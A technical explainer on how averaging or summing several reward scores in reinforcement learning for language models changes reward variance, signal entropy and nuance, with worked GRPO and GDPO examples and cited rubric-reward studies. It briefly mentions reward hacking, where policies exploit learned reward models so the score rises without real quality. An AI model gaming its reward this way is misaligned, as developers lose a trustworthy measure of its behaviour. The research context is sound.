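# How combining feedback signals affects variance, entropy and nuance in reinforcement learning for language models

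## What is the feedback signal, and which variance and entropy are meant?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a question, a scorer grades them, and a training algorithm makes the better-graded answers more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), covers two main uses. One is to make models more helpful and less harmful using human judgements. The other is to improve them at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

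Developers usually want a language model's answers to be correct, safe, readable and properly laid out. They score these qualities separately and then, in most cases, add or average the scores into a single number, a step called scalarization. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that when developers merge distinct scores, "the variance and entropy of the feedback are often dampened", and the model loses nuance and may even "collapse" into safe, average behaviour. Testing that claim requires specifying which variance and entropy are meant, because each term refers to several different quantities in this literature.

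### One training step

The model under training is the *policy*: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. A training step begins with a prompt from a dataset, to which the policy generates several responses. Each of these is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and tells the model to put its working between two tags and its final answer in a box. Two automatic checks grade every rollout. The correctness check gives 1 if the box holds 408 and 0 otherwise, and the format check gives 1 if the tags are in place and 0 otherwise. These two scores are the *component rewards*. Take four rollouts, one for each possible outcome, and merge the scores by a plain average:

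| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Merged reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The *advantage* in the last column measures how much better a rollout did than its group. The formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

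$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so rollout A gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.354 = 1.41. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

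The update then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the estimated gradient. Leaving out details of how GRPO averages over the length of each response, that estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y_i$ for prompt $x$. Every token of rollout A becomes a target for higher probability and every token of rollout D for lower. Rollouts B and C have no influence on the update, although B got the multiplication right and C got it wrong.

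Clipping and a KL penalty limit the step. Clipping removes the gradient for a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at rollout time in the direction the advantage favours. The KL penalty lowers the objective more the further the policy drifts from a reference model, which is either fixed or occasionally refreshed.

The example is a small version of a setup used in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained the model R1-Zero on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally, using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, over 10,400 steps. The table averages the two scores instead of adding them, but the choice makes no difference for GRPO. Compared with averaging, adding doubles both the merged rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages are the same.

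Some recipes that build on GRPO drop some of these parts. Wang and colleagues describe the training of OLMo 3, an open model, which omits both the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division boosts the advantages on questions where the rewards hardly differ, but that removing it gives less weight to hard questions that the policy answers correctly only occasionally. Conventions for computing the standard deviation also differ slightly. Wang and colleagues divide by $G$ inside it, as the table does, while the worked examples in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) imply division by $G - 1$, which would turn ±1.41 into ±1.22.

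### Where the scores come from

For qualities that no program can check, developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict human preferences. In the standard procedure people rank several responses to the same prompt, the developer breaks each ranking into pairs, and the network learns a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

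where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of 2 points means that the model expects people to prefer the first response about 88% of the time.

For mathematics and code, a program can check the output directly by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI relied on such checks alone for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models during long training. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

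Rubrics occupy the ground between. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, decides for each item $k$ whether the response meets it ($c_k = 1$) or not ($c_k = 0$). Each item has a weight $w_k$, and the conventional merged reward is the weighted average

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Lan and colleagues use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health prompts with expert-annotated rubrics. In one prompt, a user who takes blood pressure medication asks about a new herbal supplement. The rubric awards 5 points for accuracy and 4 for seeking the context the response needs. A response that passes only the accuracy item scores 5/9, or 0.56.

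Developers combine these sources because each leaves something out. Liu and colleagues note that users now care about more than accuracy, including efficiency, safety, coherence and gender bias. R1-Zero, for example, was trained on accuracy and format, and it reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance but improved readability. A later stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference rewards risked reward hacking.

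The gradient estimate above multiplies each rollout's term by one number, so several scores must be combined into one before the parameters are updated. The developer can choose at what point to combine them and by what rule.

### Four quantities that share the name "variance"

*Reward variance* is the spread of rewards among the responses that the current policy gives to the same prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it, and show that it equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two independent rollouts $y$ and $y'$:

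$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the policy produces the four example rollouts equally often, the reward variance of the merged score is 0.125. Reward variance depends on the policy, so the same scorer can produce high variance for one model and low variance for another. It also depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer had added the two scores instead of averaging them, the reward variance would have been 0.5, four times as large, but the ranking and the advantages would have been the same. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise rewards before comparing variances. Lan and colleagues' theorem that averaging shrinks variance is about reward variance.

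*Variance across prompts* is the spread of average rewards from one prompt to another:

$$\text{Var}_{x}\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big)$$

If a policy always solves one prompt and never solves another, their average rewards are 1 and 0. The variance across prompts is then 0.25, but the variance within each prompt is zero. GRPO compares each rollout only with others in its group, so the advantages are all zero for both prompts. A training log that reports the spread of rewards over a whole batch combines the two kinds of variance, so the spread can be wide even when the rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from.

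*Variance across criteria* belongs to a single response with component rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and average $\bar r$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2$$

The variance among a single rollout's scores is 0.25 for rollout B, which is correct but badly formatted, and zero for rollout A. A high value marks a lopsided response, and a developer may well want fewer of these. *RVPO* (2026) adds a penalty on this variance so that a good average cannot hide a neglected requirement. This does not contradict Lan and colleagues, who want to preserve variance between rollouts.

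*Gradient variance* is the sampling noise in the update itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g] \rVert^2$$

Gradient variance is the more common sense of "variance" in reinforcement learning, and Razin and colleagues warn against confusing it with reward variance. For example, suppose a policy with one adjustable parameter (the log-odds of the right answer) chooses with even odds between a right answer, worth 1, and a wrong one, worth 0. If the algorithm uses the raw reward, a single rollout gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, so the gradient variance is 0.0625. If the algorithm first subtracts the average reward of 0.5, both outcomes give an estimate of 0.25 and the gradient variance drops to zero, while the reward variance stays at 0.25. Wang and colleagues derive the general result that subtracting a baseline that does not depend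 on the response leaves the expected update unchanged, and that a well-chosen baseline makes the update less noisy. Low gradient variance is therefore desirable, even if one thinks that low reward variance is harmful.

### Two entropies, and a meaning for nuance

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. *Signal entropy* applies it to the feedback $S$ that a rollout receives:

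$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

In the running example, the pair of scores takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The merged reward takes the values 1, 0.5 and 0 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Half a bit is lost because the merged reward no longer distinguishes B from C. Reward variance depends on the scale of the rewards, but signal entropy doesn't, so dividing every reward by ten divides the variance by 100 and leaves the entropy unchanged.

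*Policy entropy* describes the model. Researchers usually compute it over the next token $v$, given the prompt and the text so far, and average over positions:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log_2 \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A policy that gives two tokens a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit at that position. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Training software often uses natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is 0.69 nats. "Entropy collapse" is a steep fall in this entropy to a very low level during training.

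A policy might spread its probability evenly over a thousand wrong answers, all in perfect format. Its entropy over whole responses is then about 10 bits, but the signal entropy is zero because every rollout earns the same scores. If the scorer always gives the same response the same scores, the signal entropy cannot exceed the policy's entropy over responses. A policy that has already narrowed therefore limits the entropy of its own signal, and anyone who finds both entropies low in the same run has to work out which fell first.

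Nuance has no standard formula, but three measurable properties cover most of what people mean by it. First, a policy should respond to each criterion separately, which shows in the pass rates for each criterion but can be hidden in a total score. Second, its answer should fit the prompt. The user with the blood pressure medication needs a warning about interactions, but a model that attaches the same warning to every health question is not adapting to the prompt. Third, where several answers are legitimate, repeated sampling should produce more than one of them. A model can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two. For instance, its replies might fit each prompt well but stay the same every time that prompt is sampled. Policy entropy can't replace a measure of any of the three, since a model can vary its wording widely while always expressing the same opinion.

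### The claim as a chain

With these terms in place, the argument against merging breaks into four links:

1. Merging compresses the signal. The feedback has less reward variance, fewer bits, or both.
2. The compressed signal teaches less. On the same data and computation, the policy improves more slowly or ends up worse.
3. The policy narrows. Its entropy falls further than it would have if the component rewards had stayed apart.
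4. The policy loses nuance, in at least one of the three senses.

Each link needs its own evidence. Compression can be studied without training because it depends only on arithmetic on the scores. Lan and colleagues, for example, used a frozen model to compare the variance of merged and separate rewards. Testing whether a model learns less from a compressed signal requires training runs that differ only in the signal. Testing for narrowing requires recording policy entropy during those runs, and testing for a loss of nuance requires examining the responses themselves. Lan and colleagues report higher HealthBench scores when the policy trains on one class of criteria at a time, but a better final score isn't enough to identify which link was responsible.

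The least obvious step is how a weak training signal leads to a narrow policy. When all rollouts in a group have the same merged reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero, and only the KL penalty moves the policy, so its outputs should stay about as varied as before. Any narrowing would have to come from the reward differences that remain after merging. Lan and colleagues suggest that a policy optimizing the merged score may give up a hard criterion such as accuracy to gain on an easy one such as completeness. That would reduce nuance in the first sense, and it could happen without any fall in policy entropy.

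## How much variance does combining rewards remove?

Averaging scores into one reward reduces variance by an amount that can be calculated from the number of scores, how much each varies from rollout to rollout, and how strongly they are correlated.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria, and a rollout's scores on them are $R_1, \dots, R_K$, with unweighted average $\bar R$. Suppose also that, among the rollouts for one prompt, each score has the same variance $s^2$ and every pair of scores has the same correlation $r$. A correlation of 1 means two scores always move together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

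The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances of its parts. Here there are $K$ variances of $s^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $r s^2$. Averaging divides the sum by $K$ and so divides its variance by $K^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\, r s^2}{K^2} = s^2\left[\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) r\right]$$

The bracket is the fraction of a single score's variance that survives in the average:

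| Scores averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Averaging ten uncorrelated criteria leaves a tenth of the variance, and averaging ten criteria with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 37% of it. When the correlation $r$ is positive, adding more criteria cannot bring the remaining fraction below $r$, because averaging cancels only the part of each score that the others do not share. The correctness and format checks for 17 × 24 fit the first row. They were uncorrelated, each with a variance of 0.25, and their average had a variance of 0.125.

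Negative correlations between the rewards reduce the variance of their average further. If a rubric rewards both brevity and completeness, and every rollout achieves exactly one of the two, then every rollout averages 0.5 and the variance is zero.

Low variance means that scores are close together. If half of all rollouts pass each of ten unrelated criteria, a single criterion gives half the rollouts a 0 and the other half a 1. When all ten are averaged, about two thirds of the rollouts score 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

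The bracket also equals the squared correlation between the average and any one of its scores, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. With ten criteria and $r = 0.3$, the merged reward's correlation with accuracy, or any other single criterion, is 0.61. At $r = 0$ it is only 0.32, so the rollout with the best total will often not be the most accurate one. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the spread of a compressed reward but can't restore this correlation.

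### The variance contraction theorem

Lan and colleagues prove a version of this result for unequal weights. They sort rubric items into $M$ classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The reward $R_m$ is the weighted share of the items in class $m$ that a response meets, and $\beta_m$ is that class's share of the rubric's total weight. The merged reward is $R = \sum_m \beta_m R_m$.

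Their Assumption B.1 has two parts. All class rewards have the same positive variance, $\sigma^2$. The correlation between any two different classes is less than a ceiling $\rho$, which itself lies strictly between 0 and 1. Write $B = \sum_m \beta_m^2$ for the sum of the squared weights. The theorem then limits the fraction of a single class's variance that the merged reward can keep:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\sigma^2} < B + (1 - B)\,\rho < 1$$

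The bound follows from expanding the variance of the weighted sum, replacing each covariance with its upper bound, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1. With equal weights, $B$ is $1/M$, and the bound becomes the bracket for a plain average, with $M$ in place of $K$ and $\rho$ in place of $r$. Uneven weights make the reduction in variance smaller. At $\rho = 0.3$, five equally weighted classes give a bound of 0.44. If one class holds 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, the bound rises to 0.76, since the merged reward is then mostly that one class.

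To check the theorem, Lan and colleagues had the frozen model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 responses to each HealthBench prompt and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judge them. They computed the variance within each group of 16 and averaged it over prompts. The table shows their results and the number of prompts whose rubric contains each class.

| Reward | Average variance within a prompt | Prompts with this class |
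|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.10 | 5,000 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 4,536 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 | 3,616 |
| Completeness | 0.18 | 2,810 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 1,491 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 | 4,423 |

This compares merged rewards with separate ones, which is the relevant comparison for the argument against merging. The merged reward keeps about 55% of the classes' average variance, so its standard deviation is about a quarter smaller. The classes vary by similar amounts, as assumed. With 55% of the variance kept, the formula for five equally weighted classes implies a correlation of about 0.44. But the average rubric covers only 3.4 of the five classes, which lowers the implied correlation to about 0.36.

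Both estimates are rough because the rows of the table cover different sets of prompts. Fewer than a third of the rubrics contain any accuracy items, and merging changes nothing when a rubric has only one class. Comparing merged and separate variance on the same prompts would avoid this problem. Still, the mix of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap this wide and consistent.

Lan and colleagues then infer a loss of nuance directly from low variance. They say the compressed signal "lacks the nuance required to distinguish high-quality responses from mediocre ones", which may lead the policy to collapse into safe, average behaviour. They reason that lower variance brings the rewards of strong and mediocre responses in a group closer together, which weakens updates that rely on advantages. The theorem doesn't establish any of this, since it includes neither policy updates nor policy entropy,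 and they qualify the claim about collapse with "potentially". Their main experiments also use GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so would cancel any shrinking of all rewards by the same factor.

### Unequal variances, and sums instead of means

The theorem says that the merged reward varies less than *every* component, and that conclusion depends on the assumption of equal variances. Take two uncorrelated scores with variances of 1 and 0.01. Their mean has a variance of (1 + 0.01)/4 = 0.2525, about 25 times that of the quieter score. A weaker statement holds without any assumption about variances or correlations:

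$$\text{Var}(R) \le \sum_m \beta_m \text{Var}(R_m)$$

Merging never produces more variance than the components have on average, but it can easily produce more than some of them have.

In a realistic case, 99% of rollouts pass a safety check and half pass a correctness check. The safety score has a variance of 0.0099. If the two scores are independent, their average has a variance of 0.065, more than six times as much. If a developer separated the rewards and trained on safety alone with groups of 16, every rollout would get the same score in about 85% of groups, so the safety reward would provide little training signal.

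Such lopsided criteria are common. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that a judge gave every rollout in a group the same verdict on 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria, across four rubric datasets and three policies. A criterion with a unanimous verdict has zero variance in its group, so the equal-variance assumption usually fails for single criteria. Lan and colleagues apply the assumption to classes, which pool several criteria and so differ less in variance, at least on average.

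Unanimous criteria also shrink the merged variance, but only because they increase the denominator of the average. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, seven of them unanimous, and the other three are independent with a variance of 0.25 each. The average over all ten has a variance of 0.0075. Averaging only the other three gives a variance of 0.083, eleven times as much, but the ranking of the rollouts and their GRPO advantages are identical in both cases.

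Adding scores instead of averaging them reverses the direction of the effect. The sum of $K$ scores has a variance of

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k R_k\Big) = K s^2\,[1 + (K-1)\,r]$$

The sum of ten criteria has variance $10s^2$ at $r = 0$ and $37s^2$ at $r = 0.3$. R1-Zero used an unweighted sum of accuracy and format, so adding the second reward raised the variance unless the two scores were strongly negatively correlated. Anyone who reports that merging raised or lowered reward variance therefore has to state the scale. The squared correlation with each criterion is safer to quote because it is the same for the sum and the mean.

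### Averaging also removes judge noise

High variance is not useful in itself. A judge that scored each response 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin would produce a variance of 0.25, more than any class in the HealthBench measurements, but the policy would learn nothing from the scores. Some of the variance in real scores comes from similar random errors, and averaging reduces that part.

To see how much, split each score into a true part and an error. Let the true parts have variance $s^2$ and correlation $r$, as before, and let the errors have variance $n^2$ and be independent of the true parts and of each other. In the average of $K$ scores, the true part has a variance of $s^2[1 + (K-1)r]/K$ and the error a variance of $n^2/K$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

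$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}} = \frac{s^2}{n^2}\,[1 + (K-1)\,r]$$

For $K = 10$ and $r = 0.3$ the bracket is 3.7. Suppose the signal and the noise in a single score each have a variance of 1, for a total of 2. Averaging ten such scores reduces the signal variance to 0.37 and the noise variance to 0.10. The total falls by more than three quarters, to 0.47, but the signal's share of it rises from 50% to 79%. The main reply to the contraction argument is therefore that we can't tell from a fall in total variance alone whether the signal has become poorer or cleaner.

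Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out the noise term for unequal weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on questions and rubrics that another model had written from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent, average to zero and have variance $\tau^2$, then the error in the merged reward has variance

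$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $W$ the total weight. $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. Ten equal weights give 10, while the blood pressure rubric, with its weights of 5 and 4, gives 1.98.

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the inverse of the sum of squared weights in the contraction theorem. Equal weights contract the signal most and also remove the most noise. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of $1 + (M_{\text{eff}} - 1)\,r$, so the noise shrinks faster than the signal whenever $r$ is positive.

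The reply depends on two conditions. The first is that the criteria overlap in what they measure. At $r = 0$ the factor is 1, because averaging shrinks the signal as fast as the noise. Yazdani and colleagues provide some evidence on how much real criteria overlap. They split each rubric at random into halves and ranked the same training rollouts by their points on each half. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.12 and 0.27, depending on the dataset. Groups in which all the scores tied counted as zero, which lowers these figures. Even so, they suggest that single criteria overlap only modestly. If $r$ were 0.1, ten criteria would improve the ratio by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.7.

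The errors must also be independent. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that systematic or correlated errors do not average away, and they had not yet checked their judge against human graders or other judges. Their judge scores all criteria in one reply, so a single misreading of the response, or a bias toward confident prose, could affect many scores at once. If the errors have a correlation of $q$, the improvement shrinks to $[1 + (K-1)r]/[1 + (K-1)q]$. With ten criteria and $r = 0.3$, the improvement falls by nearly half when $q = 0.1$ and disappears when $q = 0.3$.

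Data from Yazdani and colleagues, who collected three independent verdicts on the same responses and criteria, give an estimate of how noisy judges are. Any two verdicts agreed about 95% of the time overall, but only 89% of the time on the criteria that separate rollouts, those that between 10% and 90% of rollouts pass. An 11% disagreement rate between 0/1 verdicts implies a noise variance of about 0.055, half the expected squared difference between two verdicts. If half the rollouts pass a criterion, its total variance is 0.25, so noise would account for about a fifth of it. This estimate covers only random error, because a bias that the judge shows every time would not make its verdicts disagree.

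They also deliberately corrupted verdicts to test which way of merging them keeps the advantages closest to those from clean verdicts. They compared the plain share of criteria passed with their own reward, which infers quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. The plain share did slightly better, by 0.8 percentage points of similarity, when the errors fell at random on all criteria, but the pattern-based reward did better by 5.1 points when they fell on only 30% of the criteria. Plain averaging works best in the situation that the noise formula describes, but not when a few criteria are much less reliable than the rest.

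### Measurements on real rollouts

The pattern-based reward comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from which questions they answered correctly, as well as how many. Yazdani and colleagues treat each rubric criterion as a test question with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which describes how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A response of quality $z$ passes criterion $j$ with probability

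$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separate network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a normal prior. Two responses with the same number of points can receive different rewards, because passing a hard criterion raises the estimate more than passing an easy one.

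The model assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. The data partly supported this assumption, with the fitted quality explaining 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Under the model's assumptions, there is a proven upper limit on how well any single number computed from the verdicts can register a small change in quality, relative to its noise. If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of rubric points reaches that limit at every level of quality. A conventional weighted average of such criteria therefore loses some information, even if all of them measure the same quality.

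On the same rollouts, the item-response reward preserved more of the differences between responses to the same prompt than rubric points did. The table shows results for groups of eight from two of the datasets. A tied pair is two rollouts for the same prompt with equal rewards. The share of variance within prompts is the fraction of total reward variance that GRPO can use.

| Dataset | Reward | Tied pairs | Share of variance within prompts |
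|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rubric points | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Medical | Item response | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Science | Rubric points | 20.6% | 17.6% |
| Science | Item response | 19.1% | 24.1% |

Across all twelve combinations of dataset and policy, the item-response reward had 1.2 to 2.2 times the other reward's within-prompt share and 2% to 58% fewer ties. Both rewards are merged numbers, so this compares two ways of merging and doesn't directly show how merged rewards differ from separate ones.

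The ties do give indirect evidence. Rollouts with identical verdicts must tie under either reward, while the item-response reward should almost always separate rollouts whose verdicts differ. On Science, the item-response reward removed only 1.5 of the 20.6 percentage points of ties. The judge had probably marked most of the tied pairs identically on every criterion, so keeping the criteria separate would not have broken those ties either. On Medical, the item-response reward removed 2.2 of the 5.8 percentage points, so adding points across criteria accounts for a larger share of the ties.

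A wider spread did not reliably produce a better model. When both policies started from Qwen3.5-4B, the one trained on the item-response reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the one trained on rubric points. With two other starting models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, although the within-prompt share had risen for all three. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point difference needs repeating.

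When a developer starts with only one reward, however, adding another can increase variance. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions by searching the web. The usual reward for this task compares the final answer with the known one and penalises bad formatting. When all rollouts in a group give equally good answers, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. ARBOR adds a score for how well the model searched. A judge compares pairs of rollouts on two general rubrics, such as whether the search queries were precise. ARBOR then takes each rollout's average result, subtracts the group's mean, multiplies the difference by 0.1 and adds it to the outcome reward.

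The authors counted the groups without any reward variance before and after this addition:

| Model | Outcome reward alone | Rubric scores added | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 32.3% |

The added scores gave 32% to 42% of the uniform groups a non-zero variance. The share was 54% to 61% where every answer was wrong and 18% to 31% where every answer was right. This is a practical case of unequal variances, because the outcome reward has no variance in these groups and any differences in the added scores increase the total. The comparison is between a merged reward and a single outcome reward, so it does not test whether the policy would learn more if the two rewards were kept separate.

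Non-zero variance also doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. If the rubric scores in a uniform group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the factor of 0.1 reduces the reward variance to 0.0009. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales the advantages up to normal size. It would do the same with scores from a judge that picked winners at random. ARBOR guards against this by accepting a draft rubric only if its scores correlate with answer quality in the group that produced it, and by retiring rubrics whose correlation falls too low.

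The choice of rubrics did matter. Compared with GRPO on the outcome reward alone, ARBOR raised average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points for the three models, from smallest to largest. Liu and colleagues also tried fixed rubrics written separately for each question, which raised average accuracy by 1.3 points for the smallest model, made no difference for the middle one and lowered it by 4.1 points for the largest.

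## Which distinctions does a single reward number erase?

Signal entropy measures how many distinctions between responses are lost when scores are merged, while reward variance measures only how far apart the merged scores are.

### Ten criteria

Suppose a rubric has ten independent pass/fail criteria, and half of all rollouts pass each one. A rollout's full profile, meaning its list of ten verdicts, then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely values. A developer could train on several different summaries of that profile:

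| Feedback | Possible values | Entropy | Chance that two rollouts tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| Number of criteria passed | 11 | 2.7 bits | 17.6% |
| One criterion | 2 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1 if all ten pass, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.01 bits | 99.8% |

The count loses more than seven of the ten bits, mostly because so many profiles share the middle values. For example, 252 profiles have exactly five passes. Only 1 pair of rollouts in 1,024 has identical profiles, but about five of the 28 pairs in a group of eight tie on the count.

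Adding the criterion scores into one reward loses entropy compared with the full profile of scores, but the sum usually has more entropy than any single criterion. It never has less when the criteria are independent, but it can when they conflict. For example, if every rollout is either brief or complete but never both, each criterion carries up to 1 bit, while their sum has zero entropy because it is the same for every rollout.

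Merging criteria can also lower variance while raising entropy. In this example, a single criterion has a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 1 bit, while the average of all ten has a variance of 0.025 and an entropy of 2.7 bits. Lan and colleagues write that merging dampens both. Their claim about variance compares the merged reward with single components, but their claim about entropy generally holds only when the merged reward is compared with the whole profile. Their remedy of training on one class of criteria at a time would, in this example, give each update fewer bits than the count does.

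The all-or-nothing reward preserves by far the fewest distinctions. In 99.2% of groups of eight rollouts, none passes all ten criteria, so all eight get the same reward and every advantage is zero.

Real criteria often overlap or have unanimous verdicts, so merging them loses less information. If seven of the ten are unanimous and the other three are independent, the profile carries 3 bits and the count carries 1.8. Sometimes merging loses nothing. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rewards generated programs for valid syntax, for compiling, for running without errors and for passing every test. A program that fails one check can't pass a later one, so the four checks have five possible profiles instead of 16, and the number of passes identifies the profile.

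A developer can also keep all 10 bits by choosing unequal weights. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every profile has its own total, because every number from 0 to 1,023 has its own binary form. But these weights also impose a rigid ranking on the criteria. The top criterion outweighs the other nine combined, so a response that passes only that one scores higher than a response that passes all the others. The lowest criterion has almost no influence. Passing it adds 1 point to a reward with a standard deviation of about 296, which changes the GRPO advantage by roughly 0.003.

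Weights of 1.0001, 1.0002, 1.0004 and so on up to 1.0512 keep all 10 bits too, without letting one criterion dominate. But two responses that meet the same number of criteria then differ by less than 0.1 points, and which one ranks higher depends on arbitrary decimals in the weights. The two rewards still count as distinct values when entropy is calculated, however small or meaningless the difference is.

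### Adding and dividing

GRPO discards information at two steps, which people often confuse when they discuss merged rewards. Adding the scores gives a correct but badly formatted answer the same reward as a wrong but well-formatted one, which is why rollouts B and C tied in the 17 × 24 example. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can then make a 1-point gap between rewards equal to a 2-point gap.

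Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, illustrate the problem with two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. Each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2, which allows six combinations if order doesn't matter. GRPO turns these into only two sets of advantages. Both advantages are zero when the totals are equal, and they are −0.7071 and +0.7071 when the totals differ, whether by 1 or by 2. Liu and colleagues argue that totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger update than totals of 0 and 1, because the better rollout satisfies both requirements instead of one.

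The loss in this example comes from dividing by the standard deviation, so it would also occur with a single reward that ranged from 0 to 2. With two rollouts, the standard deviation is always proportional to the gap between them, so the size of the gap cancels. Larger groups lose less because division removes only the group's overall scale and preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. For totals of 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives advantages of −1, 0 and +1, in which the larger gap is still twice the smaller one.

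Leaving out the division restores the scale. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of ±1. B and C still can't be told apart, because their totals are equal.

### What GDPO separates

GDPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them up. For rollout $i$ and component reward $k$:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k A_i^{(k)}$$

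A reward that is the same across the group contributes zero. GDPO then standardises the sums over the training batch so that the advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without this step.

The next table shows the result of each method on their two-rollout example, before the batch step. Where both rollouts total 1, it has separate entries for passing the same criterion and passing different ones.

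| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 1 and 1, same criterion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
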